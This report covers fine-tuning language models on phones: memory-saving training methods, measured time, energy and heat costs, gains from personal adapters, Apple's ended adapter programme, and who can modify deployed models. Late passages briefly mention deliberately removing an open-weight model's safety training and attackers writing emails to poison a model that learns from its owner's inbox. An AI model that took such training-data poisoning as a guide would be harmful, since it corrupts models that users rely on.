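| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.3 | 18.0 | 554 | 662 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.9 | 9.5 | 564 | 569 |
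| Gemma 3 4B | 16.9 | 28.6 | 962 | 1,029 |

Once backpropagation handles one block at a time, it needs little more memory than MeZO, although the largest model slightly exceeded Song and Tang's 1 GB target. MeZO's steps are faster, but it needs far more of them. In a simulation on servers, the researchers trained the same five models to predict words in Wikipedia text. Backpropagation improved them considerably within 100 steps. MeZO had a higher loss and lower accuracy after 100,000 steps than backpropagation after 1,000. At the speeds measured for Qwen2.5 3B, 100,000 steps of MeZO would take about 12 days, and 1,000 steps of backpropagation about 5 hours. On the smallest model, three improved versions of MeZO learned faster than the original but still did worse than backpropagation.

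Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared MeZO's gradient estimates with exact gradients for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The average cosine similarity was 0.001, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They conclude that the estimates are essentially random.

A near-zero cosine similarity between MeZO's random direction z and the gradient explains why MeZO is slow, but it doesn't show that MeZO can't learn. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity to the gradient of about 0.8/√d, ignoring its sign, or roughly 0.0006 for an adapter with 2 million weights. MeZO should therefore produce a value near zero even when it works as intended. Its two passes show which way along z is downhill, and many tiny improvements can add up.

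Other results are more favourable to MeZO. The survey *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, MeZO was competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks while using a twelfth of the memory. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues that under a fixed memory limit, MeZO leaves room for a larger model, which can be more accurate given enough training time. MeBP weakens this argument because its memory use is close to MeZO's.

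The time problem has led to many variants. *TerMeZO* (2026) lists some that change only selected weights or layers, some that reduce noise in the estimates, and some for quantized models. *MobiZO* (Gao, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2024) tries several random changes at once. The changed copies of the model differ only in the adapter's small B matrices, so the device can load the large frozen weights once and use them for every copy. On a server GPU, this made training up to 1.9 times as fast as using MeZO to train an adapter, and up to 4.3 times as fast as using it to train all the weights.

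After 20,000 training steps with Llama 2 7B, MobiZO reached 94.2 per cent accuracy on judging whether film reviews were positive, against 95.4 per cent for backpropagation on the same kind of adapter. The gap was wider on easy science questions, at 73.8 per cent against 81.3. On a OnePlus 12 phone, one training step on 16 examples of 128 tokens each took 5.8 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 20,000 steps would take about 32 hours.

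Zheng and colleagues found a much larger gap between MeZO and backpropagation when they trained three models to choose tags for films. MeZO reached 35 to 38 per cent accuracy, and for one model, none of the saved versions was significantly better than the untrained model. Backpropagation on a phone reached 57 to 61 per cent after one pass through the data. MeZO can come close to backpropagation on some tasks and fail on others, and a phone that trains on its owner's data may not have a large test set for checking which has happened.

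Zeroth-order training also had the advantage of being able to use the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip whose software usually supports only inference. Gao and colleagues put the whole method inside the forward pass so that an unmodified inference program could run it. Zheng and colleagues have since shown that an NPU can also do the heavy multiplications of backpropagation, using the same stored weights for the forward and backward passes. Using the NPU cut the time for one step to 62 seconds, from 251 seconds on an optimized processor-only version.

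### MeSP: storing less during backpropagation

General-purpose training software works out the backward pass automatically and may keep values longer than necessary. Park and colleagues derived the backward pass for LoRA by hand, so that their program, MeSP, controls exactly when to store, recompute or delete each value.

For example, an adapter calculates a small intermediate result, h = xA, before multiplying by B. The backward pass uses h to calculate the gradient of B. MeSP recalculates h from x and A, which are already available at that point, instead of storing it. Its gradients are mathematically identical to MeBP's.

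For Qwen2.5 0.5B with 256-token examples, memory fell from 361 MB with MeBP to 136 MB, while the time per step rose from 0.68 to 0.86 seconds. For the 3B model, memory fell from 638 to 368 MB and the time rose from 3.2 to 4.1 seconds. Most of the memory saving came from managing values other than h more tightly. Recalculating h, which Park and colleagues present as their key insight, contributed only 30 of the 269 MB saved on the 3B model, which needed 399 MB when they stored h instead.

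These savings are relative to Park and colleagues' own version of MeBP. They used adapters of rank 8, plain gradient descent and an Apple device that they don't identify, whereas Song and Tang used rank 16 and an iPhone. With MeBP, the 3B model's training steps were more than five times as fast in Park and colleagues' set-up. The results for MeZO also differ. On the 0.5B model, it used 1 MB less memory than MeBP in Song and Tang's test and 118 MB less in Park and colleagues'. Subtracting 62 per cent from Song and Tang's figures therefore wouldn't reliably give MeSP's memory use on an iPhone.

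### Compressing activations and training fewer layers

An adapter normally calculates a separate correction for each token, and training has to store the intermediate results for each one. Tenison and colleagues' method, LARS, calculates one correction for the whole text. It averages the internal representations of all the tokens, adds the last token's representation, and passes the sum through a small trainable network. The model then adds the network's output at every position. The adapter's stored results no longer grow with the length of the text, though the frozen model's activations still do.

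With 1,024 tokens, LARS used 23 per cent less memory than LoRA on a GPU and 47.8 per cent less on an ordinary processor. Both were server chips, and the processor test still needed 16.9 GB, so it is weak evidence of how LARS would perform on a phone. LARS also trained more slowly on that processor, at 112 tokens per second against LoRA's 174. Its accuracy on reasoning tests was close to LoRA's, but its summaries scored lower for word overlap with human summaries, at 0.277 against 0.302. LARS gives every token the same correction, which could plausibly lose detail.

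Another option is to train only the layers nearest the output. Backpropagation can stop at the earliest layer that has an adapter, so the layers before it need only a forward pass. Geyko and colleagues found that putting adapters in only the last 24 of 36 blocks raised training speed by 34 to 45 per cent. In a server test on film tagging, this gave an accuracy of 47.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent when every block had adapters. Memory use hardly changed, because checkpointing had already removed most of the activations and the frozen weights remained in memory.

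On microcontrollers, training fewer layers can determine whether learning is possible. A frozen layer needs no gradients or optimizer values for its weights, and the device doesn't have to keep the inputs needed to calculate those gradients. The depth camera's model has only 107,000 parameters, but full fine-tuning with Adam at 16 bits would take about 856 kB before activations. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small convolutional network, a type often used for images, in 256 KB of memory. Song and Tang attribute this result to quantization, training only a small part of the network, and software designed together with the training method.

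Much of the work since then has focused on choosing which parts of a model to train. TinyTrain (2024) adapts the choice to the task and the device's resources, and AdaBet (2026) selects layers without computing gradients first. PockEngine (2023) skips the gradients of less important layers. It has also fine-tuned a language model, but on an embedded GPU, which is much more powerful than a microcontroller. The 2022 network and the depth camera's model are small and specialized, so training them on a microcontroller doesn't mean that a language model could be trained in as little memory.

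### Leaving the backward pass to a server

If a device can run a model but can't train it, a server can do the rest. In Li and colleagues' system, MobiLLM, the device keeps the frozen model and the server trains a separate side network:

1. The device runs its private examples forwards through the frozen model.
2. It compresses the activations from selected layers to 4 bits and sends them to the server, along with the correct answers.
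3. The server feeds the activations into the side network, calculates the loss and does all the backpropagation.
4. The device can later download the trained side network and use it with its own copy of the model.

For OPT-1.3B, the device needed 4.5 GB of memory, compared with 14.6 GB for LoRA. The system reached its final accuracy up to 2.3 times as fast as the methods it was compared with. With a smaller model, its average accuracy was 78.8 per cent, compared with 80.4 per cent for LoRA.

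Sending activations to a server takes a lot of bandwidth. *Eco-MobiLLM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 200 MB for a batch of eight 256-token examples. Its method sends activations only once, and only for the tokens that count towards the loss. The server stores them with the correct answers and reuses them for the rest of training. This reduces traffic at least 17-fold but leaves a lasting record of the user's data on the server.

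In Li and colleagues' tests, which mostly involved sorting sentences into categories, the raw inputs stayed on the device but the correct answers went to the server, so their claim that the data never leave the device is only partly true. If a phone is learning to write like its owner, the correct answer at each position is the next word she wrote, so the server receives her messages. The activations may reveal more. Li and colleagues expect them to be hard to turn back into the original text, while Peng and colleagues warn that intermediate data can expose it. Since the server does the training, this is on-device learning only in a loose sense, and anyone who chooses it for privacy should first check what the device uploads.

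The methods below can be combined, and MeBP already includes the first three. The figures come from different models and devices, so they show the kind of trade-off each method involves but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Memory saved | Time added | Accuracy lost | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 20.9 to 14.6 GB for OPT-1.3B | None; about a third less arithmetic | 0.6 points on average | Nothing |
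| 4-bit quantization | Nearly three quarters of the memory for frozen weights | Time to decompress weights | Depends on the model; ruined the gradients of one recurrent hybrid | Nothing |
| Gradient checkpointing | 22% at 32 tokens, 47% at 256 | 18–30% | None | Nothing |
| MeBP | Trains a 3B model in 662 MB | 43–94% more per step than MeZO, but far fewer steps | None beyond the effects of LoRA and quantization | Nothing |
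| MeSP | 42–62% compared with MeBP | 27–31% per step | None compared with MeBP | Nothing |
| MeZO | Up to 16% compared with MeBP on an iPhone | Often 10 to 100 times as many steps | About 1 to 26 points, depending on the task and version | Nothing |
| LARS | 23% on a GPU and 47.8% on a processor, compared with LoRA | About a third fewer tokens per second on a processor | Little on reasoning; worse summaries | Nothing |
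| Adapters in the last 24 of 36 blocks | At most 6% | None; 34–45% faster | About 1 point | Nothing |
| MobiLLM | 14.6 to 4.5 GB for OPT-1.3B, compared with LoRA | None with a fast connection; up to 2.3 times as fast | 1.6 points with a smaller model | Activations and correct answers |

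## What does it cost to train a model on a phone, and what does the user gain?

A complete training run repeats one step a thousand times or more while the phone heats up and drains its battery, so the time for a single step is a poor guide to what the whole run requires. Geyko and colleagues measured complete runs with the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro, then tested whether personal adapters improved the model's answers. The electricity cost almost nothing, but the longer runs occupied the phone for hours, and on most tasks the answers improved little or not at all.

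### The training runs

The data came from LaMP, a benchmark of tasks in which a person's past records should help a model predict something about that person. In the rating task, the model reads a product review and predicts the writer's rating, from 1 to 5 stars. Geyko and colleagues picked five heavy users with 405 to 987 past reviews each.

Training had two stages. The researchers first trained a task adapter on many users' records so that the model would learn the task, merged the adapter into the base weights, and compressed the result to 4 bits. The phone then trained a second adapter on only one user's reviews. Only the second stage needs private data from the phone, and a developer can do the first stage once, on a server, for everyone.

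The phone could train on reviews of up to 1,024 tokens, which took 4.1 GB of memory. Of the reviews, 92 per cent fit within that length, and the software truncated the rest. The app needed special permission from Apple to use that much memory. Without it, iOS shut training down at 750 tokens. The phone could train the larger Qwen3-8B only on examples of up to 256 tokens, and just 0.3 per cent of the reviews were that short.

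The phone went through each history three times, one review per step.

| Reviews in the history | Training tokens, all three passes | Time plugged in | Time on battery | Share of a full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 million | 1.9 hours | 1.7 hours | 47% |
| 448 | 1.27 million | 4.1 hours | not tested | not tested |
| 500 | 1.16 million | 3.6 hours | not tested | not tested |
| 550 | 1.11 million | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 80% |
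| 987 | 2.35 million | 7.2 hours | battery ran out after 3.6 hours, 55% of the way through | 93% |

The 448-review history took longer than the 550-review one because its reviews were longer. Time and energy depend on the number of tokens, approximately as follows:

time in seconds = 0.0112 × tokens + 13

energy in joules = 0.04 × tokens

An app could therefore estimate both before training starts. That would be useful, because the phone twice started the 550-review run with 85 per cent charge and shut down just before finishing.

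### What one run costs

The 405-review run on battery shows how little of the cost is electricity.

1. Three passes over 405 reviews make 1,215 training steps and 0.64 million tokens.
2. The run took 1.74 hours and used 26.2 kJ more than the phone would have used sitting idle with its screen on.
3. The battery holds 55.6 kJ, so the run used 47 per cent of a charge.
4. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kJ, so 26.2 kJ is about 0.007 kWh. At an assumed price of 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about a tenth of a cent.

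The figure leaves out the 1.6 kJ that the idle phone would have used anyway and the energy lost in charging. Even if these doubled the cost, it would still be a fifth of a cent. More seriously, the figure omits battery wear and the almost two hours when the owner couldn't use her phone, because the training app had to stay on the screen. The developer also has to pay for the task adapter and the software. If the phone retrains from the beginning whenever the owner has written enough new reviews, each run wears the battery and makes her wait again.

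### Why the phone slows down

Every run slowed to about half its initial speed, probably because the chip reached its temperature limit and iOS lowered its clock frequency to stop it getting hotter. When plugged in, the phone started at 166 tokens per second and settled between 83 and 89. Half of the drop came within about six minutes, and the speed was within 5 per cent of its final level after at most 38 minutes. A test lasting a minute or two would therefore overestimate the speed of a long run by about a factor of two.

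An idle phone recovers quickly. After an hour of training, it regained 95 per cent of the lost speed within six minutes, which suggests training in bursts. Geyko and colleagues tried three such schedules on a hot phone, and all of them completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training:

- a one-second pause after every step: 8 to 9 per cent fewer
- a three-second pause after every step: 21 to 22 per cent fewer
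- ten minutes of training followed by two minutes of rest: 11 to 12 per cent fewer

The pauses did cool the phone and make each step faster, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. The researchers' explanation is that a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so it uses more energy for the same calculation. In a long run, the phone's speed is roughly

tokens per second = power it can sustain ÷ energy per token

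The run on battery averaged 4.2 watts and about 0.041 joules per token, which gives 102 tokens per second. The phone can sustain only as much power as its body can shed as heat. Better software can still reduce the energy per token, which lets a long run use less energy and finish sooner.

### The software bottleneck

The largest such saving came from fixing MLX's routine for reading quantized weights in the backward pass. Before the fix, MLX used a slower general-purpose routine, and at 250 tokens or more the backward pass took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as the forward pass, although it should need only about twice the arithmetic.

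The faster routine looked up weights in the wrong positions and could read and write past the end of a matrix. Nobody had noticed the errors because no training program or test ever called the routine.

The researchers trained the 405-review adapter with the old software and the repaired version, starting from the same battery charge. Training took 2.55 hours and 39.3 kJ with the old version, and 1.74 hours and 26.2 kJ with the repaired one. The repair made the complete run 1.47 times as fast and cut energy use by a third, while the loss fell in almost the same way. MLX now uses the repaired routine by default.

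Their audit covered ten software packages. Only ExecuTorch had such a routine, and it had been added just a month earlier. Of the other nine, six can't run a backward pass on quantized weights at all, and three first convert the weights back to a larger format. When Geyko and colleagues did this conversion on the iPhone, the backward pass took 12 to 44 per cent longer than with the repaired routine and needed 1.1 to 1.5 GB more memory.

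The audit did not cover every available program. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) describes a modified version of llama.cpp, a popular inference program, that can train models with quantized weights on a phone's graphics processor. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for eight passes over a training set took 13 hours on one phone chip and 61 hours on another.

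Software that has the routine can still be slow. Zheng and colleagues ran a later version of Tether's software on two Android phones with a 3-billion-parameter model and got 3.9 and 5.1 tokens per second. Their own system, which uses the phone's NPU, was 13 to 19 times as fast on the same phones.

### Limits on background training

The obvious time to train is at night, when the phone is charging and nobody is using it. Training an adapter isn't urgent, and the app can save its progress, which is only a few megabytes, after every step. Phones already wait until they are charging to index photos and run backups.

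iOS makes an exception for none of this. Ordinary background tasks get a few minutes and no access to the graphics processor. Apple does offer a type of background task that can use it, but not on every device, and the iPhone 17 Pro reported that it had no graphics processor available for such tasks. An app also gets little information for planning a run. It can't choose the clock frequency or read the temperature, only a warning level with four settings, which took 26 minutes to return to normal after training. An app that waited for it would lose about 20 minutes after the phone had recovered nearly all its speed.

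Android lets an app keep working in the background and check a forecast of how close the phone is to overheating. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on Android, a training run that stopped twice for other uses of the phone produced exactly the same adapter as an uninterrupted run, so interruptions are not a technical reason to keep training in the foreground.

### How much personal adapters help

Most of the improvement in Geyko and colleagues' tests needed no training on the phone. In the movie-tagging task, the model predicts which tag a particular user would give a film. Putting four of the user's past records in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 13.6 to 27.8 per cent. The task adapter alone reached 46.8 per cent, although it had not been trained on data from the test users. With retrieval, it reached 54.7 per cent, and this combination scored best on all seven LaMP tasks.

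The researchers then measured what a personal adapter adds for people with long histories. They trained each adapter on the person's earlier records and tested it on the most recent ones. The model had the task adapter and one retrieved record both with and without the personal adapter, so any gain came on top of retrieval.

| Task | Measure | Without personal adapter | With personal adapter | Test queries per user |
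|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, on the phone | Accuracy | 0.366 | 0.486 | 33 |
| Movie tagging, on a server | Accuracy | 0.361 | 0.488 | 33 |
| News categories | Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.811 | 123 |
| News headlines | Word overlap | 0.158 | 0.159 | 67 |
| Identifying a cited paper | Accuracy | 0.634 | 0.634 | 1.2 |
| Product ratings | Average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.205 | 1.1 |
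| Paraphrasing tweets | Word overlap | 0.535 | 0.530 | 1.1 |
| Titles of scholarly papers | Word overlap | 0.494 | 0.486 | 1.1 |

Movie tagging is the only task with a large gain. Training each person's adapter on their own records raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. To check that the gain came from the user's own history, the researchers also trained each adapter on somebody else's records, which raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Adapters trained on the phone were about as good as those trained on the server, so training on a phone doesn't seem to reduce quality.

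The 12-point gain on the phone is an average over all test queries. The average gain per user was only 2.7 points, because people with long histories gained most and also supplied more of the queries. Suppose that one heavy user has 200 queries and gains 17 points, while nine light users have 10 queries each and gain 1 point. The average over users is

(17 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 2.6 points

and the average over queries is

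(200 × 17 + 90 × 1) / 290 = 12 points

These numbers are invented, but the real data have a similar pattern. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. The average for people with a similar history is more useful than either overall figure to someone deciding whether to let her phone train.

Training also took much less time and energy for users with short histories. The median movie-tagging user had 36 records, and the median training time was 3 minutes. At 0.04 joules per token, that training would use roughly 1 per cent of a battery charge.

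The long runs were for product ratings, where the evidence of a benefit is weak. The average error fell by 0.018 stars over about 110 test queries, or two stars in total. This task and three others had only about one test query per user, so small changes in their results may be due to chance.

The results are also discouraging for a phone that learns to write like its owner. Personal adapters made almost no difference on headlines, titles and tweets, the tasks closest to this. But word overlap is a crude measure of style, and a draft could sound more like the owner without sharing more words with what she wrote.

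It is also unclear how much of the movie-tagging gain requires a personal adapter. Both versions of the model had only one retrieved record, and the researchers did not test whether retrieving more would narrow the gap. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) instead gives each user a learned prefix, which is a small set of trained values that the model processes along with the request. On movie tagging, this was 7.2 points more accurate than the best version of the method that Geyko and colleagues followed.

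### MobileFineTuner and the health assistant

Geng and colleagues trained smaller models on Android phones, but their runs took much longer. They used MobileFineTuner, a program that runs only on the phone's main processor. On an iQOO 15, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on questions about everyday physical tasks took 178 hours and an estimated 536 kJ, nearly ten times the energy in the iPhone's battery. A model half that size took 39 hours. The energy figures are rougher than the iPhone's because they rely on the manufacturer's power profile for the phone. The training sets also differ, so the results can't be used to tell which phone is better. Much of the gap probably comes from software, since MobileFineTuner ran these tests without an optimized library for matrix arithmetic.

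The program can also save battery power by pausing after each training step when the charge is below 80 per cent. With these pauses, a Huawei nova 9 Pro training a 270-million-parameter model charged from 10 to 100 per cent in 3 hours instead of 4. The pauses reduced the work done per hour on the iPhone, but an owner who needs a full battery by morning might still want them.

For the health assistant, 28 students wore smartwatches for three months. Each student's phone turned the watch's records into 8,000 questions and answers, such as whether the student had been moving enough recently, and used them to fine-tune a half-billion-parameter model at night. GPT-5.5 scored the assistants' answers from 0 to 5. On average, the fine-tuned models scored higher than the original in all five categories of question.

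That shows the models learned the task, but it is weak evidence that the students got better advice. GPT-5.5 also wrote the templates for the questions and answers, and rules on the phone chose which answer template to fill in, so the model was learning to imitate answers the rules could already produce. The scores came from a language model, not from students or doctors. The runs that took over 100 hours used prepared datasets to simulate the data that would build up over long-term use.

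Another test compared fine-tuning with retrieval on 1,600 questions from one student, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Fine-tuning scored higher than retrieval, and the two together scored highest, as in the LaMP tests. But this test ran on other hardware, and one student is too few to show how much others would gain.

### Which costs can still fall?

Making the adapter's own calculations faster would save little, because they took up only about 7 per cent of each step on the iPhone even after the repair to MLX. Developers can save more by making fewer passes over the history or training only the later layers, if the adapter stays good enough. They can also save energy by moving the frozen model's calculations from the main processor to the NPU, which cut the energy per token by about two thirds in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

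Another approach would avoid training on each phone. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), the developer trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that turns a user's text into a personal adapter. The phone only has to run the hypernetwork. The result is still a field update, because the weights change to suit one person.

The battery limits training only while the phone is unplugged. Training on the 987-review history drained a full charge when it was little more than halfway done, but it finished in 7.2 hours on a charger. Apple could let this kind of training run routinely overnight by changing its rules for background work.

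Heat is harder to avoid. Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 882 examples, a workload meant to represent one night's update. Training took 7.8 to 9 hours, but only with an external cooler attached to the phone. Without the cooler, one phone reached Android's "severe" heat level after about 18 minutes of continuous training. With automatic pauses, it stayed cool enough to continue at an average of 27 tokens per second. At that speed, the full 1.48-million-token update would take about 15 hours, which is longer than a night.

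## Who can change a deployed model, and how often, once training is cheap?

Almost anyone can afford a training run that uses a tenth of a cent of electricity. But changing a deployed model also requires access to its weights, suitable data, the skill to train and test it, and permission to install the result. Cheaper training helps with only some of these requirements, as the table shows for six groups who might want to make a change.

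| Who | Already has | What cheaper training removes | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Weights, training data, engineers, data centres | Much of the cost of a separate version for each user | Reaching the copies; getting users' data |
| The operating system's maker | Control over what runs on the device and when | The need to upload users' data for training | Users' consent; testing the results |
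| An app developer | Data from its own app | The server bill | Finding weights it may change; the system's rules |
| An organisation that runs devices | The devices and records of its own work | The need to send confidential records to a contractor | Shortage of engineers; the manufacturer's locks |
| A user | One device and personal data | The need for a powerful computer | Lack of skill, unless an app does the work |
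| An intruder | Nothing by right | The need for separate hardware | Breaking in, or getting examples into the training data |

### The developer and the operating system's maker

The company that trained a model has the original weights and tests, so cheaper training mainly lets it make more versions. It may still be unable to update copies that are already deployed. For example, Google can release a better version of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but it can't replace the copies on other people's machines.

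Apple doesn't have this problem because it supplies both the model and the operating system. It built its current models in collaboration with Google. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists three versions of the on-device model so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0.

The operating system's maker also controls what other developers can do. Apple decides how much memory an app can use and whether it can train in the background. It also keeps apps' data separate, so another company's app can't read what the owner wrote in Apple's Messages. Apple could build the phone that learns its owner's style overnight with only the owner's permission, but an outside developer would need Apple to change several rules first.

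### App developers and Apple's adapter toolkit

In 2025, Apple began letting app developers train adapters for the language model on its devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes the procedure:

1. The developer joins Apple's developer programme, accepts the toolkit's terms and downloads the model files for a particular system version.
2. The developer collects pairs of prompts and good responses. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one.
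3. A Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, trains a LoRA adapter on them.
4. The developer tests the adapter for quality and safety. Apple leaves the design of these tests to the developer.
5. To ship the adapter, the developer asks Apple for an entitlement, a permission attached to the app. Training and local testing don't require one.
6. The developer puts the adapter, a file of about 160 MB, on a server, and each user's device downloads the one that matches its system.
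7. When Apple changes the model, the developer trains and tests a new adapter, and keeps the old one available for people who haven't updated.

Reducing the compute needed for training would help only with the third step, which already needed fairly little. The developer guide *Training Custom Adapters* says training takes hours and, with some optimization, can run on consumer hardware. Collecting thousands of good examples and testing the result for every model version probably took more work. Apple warned that adapters had "steep requirements" and advised developers to first try better prompts or let the model call outside tools for information.

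Apple has since ended the programme. Version 26.0.0 is the toolkit's last release, and it doesn't work with system versions 27 and later. A developer whose apps relied on adapters asked in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, whether a version for the new systems was coming. The reply was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." It evidently came from Apple staff, because the writer offered to update the toolkit's page. Apple gave no reason in the thread or on that page.

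These developers still had their computers, training data and finished adapters. Training was as cheap as before, but once their users moved to the new system, the adapters were useless.

In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer called the toolkit deprecated and suggested Core AI for more customization. Apple had introduced Core AI in June 2026 to run custom models on its devices, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Core AI doesn't directly replace the toolkit, because the functions in Apple's *Core AI* documentation run models but don't train them or let developers modify Apple's own model.

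App developers can instead fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, convert it to Apple's format and ship it in an app. Apple's *Core AI Models* collection has recipes for converting popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also includes instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the developer needs less specialist skill. Apple's *LanguageModel* documentation describes an interface that lets an app use another model in much the same way as Apple's. *WWDC26 Foundation Models Year Two* (2026) says this can be an open-weight model running on the device.

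Apple has therefore closed its own model to outside changes while making it easier to use models that developers can change as they like. These models take up much more storage. The smallest in Google's Gemma 4 family takes 2.58 GB, according to Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers, or about 16 times as much as one of Apple's adapters. The developer also takes on more of the safety work. Apple's model comes with guardrails that flag sensitive content in its inputs and outputs, but Apple documents them only for its own model, so they may not apply to others.

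### Open-weight models

Nobody needs an entitlement to fine-tune an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can train it on any data and keep using the result, even if the developer withdraws the model. They still have to meet Apple's rules to put the fine-tuned model in an app for other people's iPhones, but not to run it on their own laptop.

Developers of open-weight models often encourage others to modify them. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents the largest Gemma 4 model as a foundation for fine-tuning. Some developers also supply data. OpenBMB, a Chinese laboratory founded by a Tsinghua University research group and the company ModelBest, released a 2-billion-parameter on-device model along with much of its training material. According to the *MiniCPM5-2B* model card, this material includes 500,000 examples for teaching a model to carry out tasks with tools. Small companies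 without the resources to write that many examples can download them.

People can also use this freedom to remove an open-weight model's safety training on purpose. Lower training costs make little difference here because the developer gave up control when it published the weights.

### Organisations, users and intruders

A delivery company with 5,000 handheld computers could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records, test it and install it on all of them. It would need one good workstation and someone who knows how to use it. If training took little enough compute to run on the handhelds themselves, each one could adapt to its driver's accent or regular route. But the company would then have to maintain 5,000 different models, and it may take on legal responsibility for the changes. If the manufacturer only allows its own software on the handhelds, the company can't do any of this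 without the manufacturer's help.

An individual user usually has the right data but not the skill to train a model. If an app handles the training, she may only have to turn on a setting. She can see whether the model's drafts sound more like her, but she can't easily tell whether it has also become less accurate or, by accident, less safe. Her permission matters for privacy, but it isn't a check on the update's quality.

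An intruder who controls a device can already replace its model with one trained elsewhere, so being able to train on the device saves the intruder little effort. The greater risk is that on-device training lets people influence the model without breaking in. The phone in the earlier example learns only from messages its owner has sent, which gives strangers little opportunity. If it also learned from incoming email, everyone who wrote to her would supply training examples, and an attacker could write emails specifically to influence the model.

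### What does local training add to a rented server?

People could already rent a server cheaply to fine-tune a small model. For example, the iPhone run on 405 product reviews processed 0.64 million tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, each token takes about four operations per weight: a multiplication and an addition on the way forwards, and the same again on the way back. The total is

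3 billion × 0.64 million × 4 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

If a rented graphics processor does 100 trillion useful operations per second, the job takes 77 seconds. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that costs about 6 cents, plus a little for loading the model. The phone used a tenth of a cent of electricity but took 1.7 hours, and few people would choose it to save 6 cents.

Privacy is a better reason to train on the phone. To train on a rented server, the owner has to send her messages to another company and trust it to protect and delete them. On her own phone, she can train on messages, health records or a diary without showing them to anyone.

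Local training also means that no provider can refuse the job or keep a record of it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples, turn down a customer and close an account. Someone training on a diary may be glad to avoid that, and so may someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests. Phones change this only slightly, because anyone with a suitable Mac or gaming computer could already train privately. MacRumors reports that Apple's MLX software can now split a training job across several Macs. Providers that rent out whole machines may not look at what their customers train, either.

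The biggest change is that training can repeat automatically. Renting a server takes an account, a payment and a decision to start. Once an app has permission to train overnight, it can do so every week without anyone deciding again, and the owner may forget that it is happening.

### 520 million versions a year

Suppose ten million phones each update their model once a week. In a year they produce

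10 million × 52 = 520 million versions

Apple, by comparison, has released three versions of its on-device model since iOS 26 came out in September 2025. Each phone's new version would replace the previous week's, and many would differ only slightly from the one before. But ten million different models would still be in use at any time, and the developer would have tested none of them in its exact form.

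If every update were as large as the 405-review run, updating the models on ten million phones weekly would cost about $33 million a year on rented servers, at 6 cents per run. Running the updates on the phones would cost their owners a little over half a million dollars a year in electricity, or about 5 cents each. A developer paying for servers has a reason to ask whether weekly updates are worth it, but that reason mostly disappears when the owners pay and barely notice the cost.

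A large company could afford to test this many versions, since a one-minute test of each would keep about 990 computers busy all year. The difficulty is getting access to the models. Each phone would have to either run the test itself or upload an adapter trained on private messages, which would give up some of the privacy that was the reason for training locally.

Official releases would still limit how long personal changes last. An adapter works only with the version of the base model it was made for, which is why app developers had to retrain theirs when Apple changed its model. Personal adapters would have the same problem, so after a system update the phone would have to train a new one from saved examples or lose what it had learned. The model's developer could use an update to clear every personal change at once, but people who valued their adapters might put off updating, even when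 the new version fixed a safety problem.

### How capable are the models on phones?

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. Removing a model's refusals gives a criminal very little if the model can barely write a coherent paragraph, but it is more serious if the model can solve hard technical problems or carry out a long task with other software. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, the two smallest Gemma 4 models can run completely offline on phones, where no server filter can check their answers.

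Phone-sized models have improved quickly. Google reported that the larger of its previous phone models scored 11.6 per cent on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. In July 2026, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML, which compresses models, shrank it from 54 GB to 3.9 GB by storing each weight as +1 or −1, with a shared scale for each group of weights. The model averaged 91.7 per cent on four mathematics problem sets, including AIME 2025. If that is a plain average, it scored at least 67 per cent on AIME 2025, even with perfect scores on the other three.

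Compression did more damage to other abilities. In PrismML's own results, the score for tool calling, in which a model operates other software, dropped from 80 to 66 for the version that fits on a phone, although the company writes that it stays within a few points of the original. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a less compressed successor that solved 75.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, compared with 80.6 per cent for the uncompressed model. The successor takes up 5.9 GB, nearly all the memory an iPhone app can use, so it is better suited to a laptop, though PrismML says that it runs on iPhones too.

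OpenBMB's newest model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, has 15 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion for each token. It scored 32 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where a gold medal required 29, according to Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026). On an iPhone 18 Pro Max, it produces 30 tokens per second and uses about 3 GB of memory.

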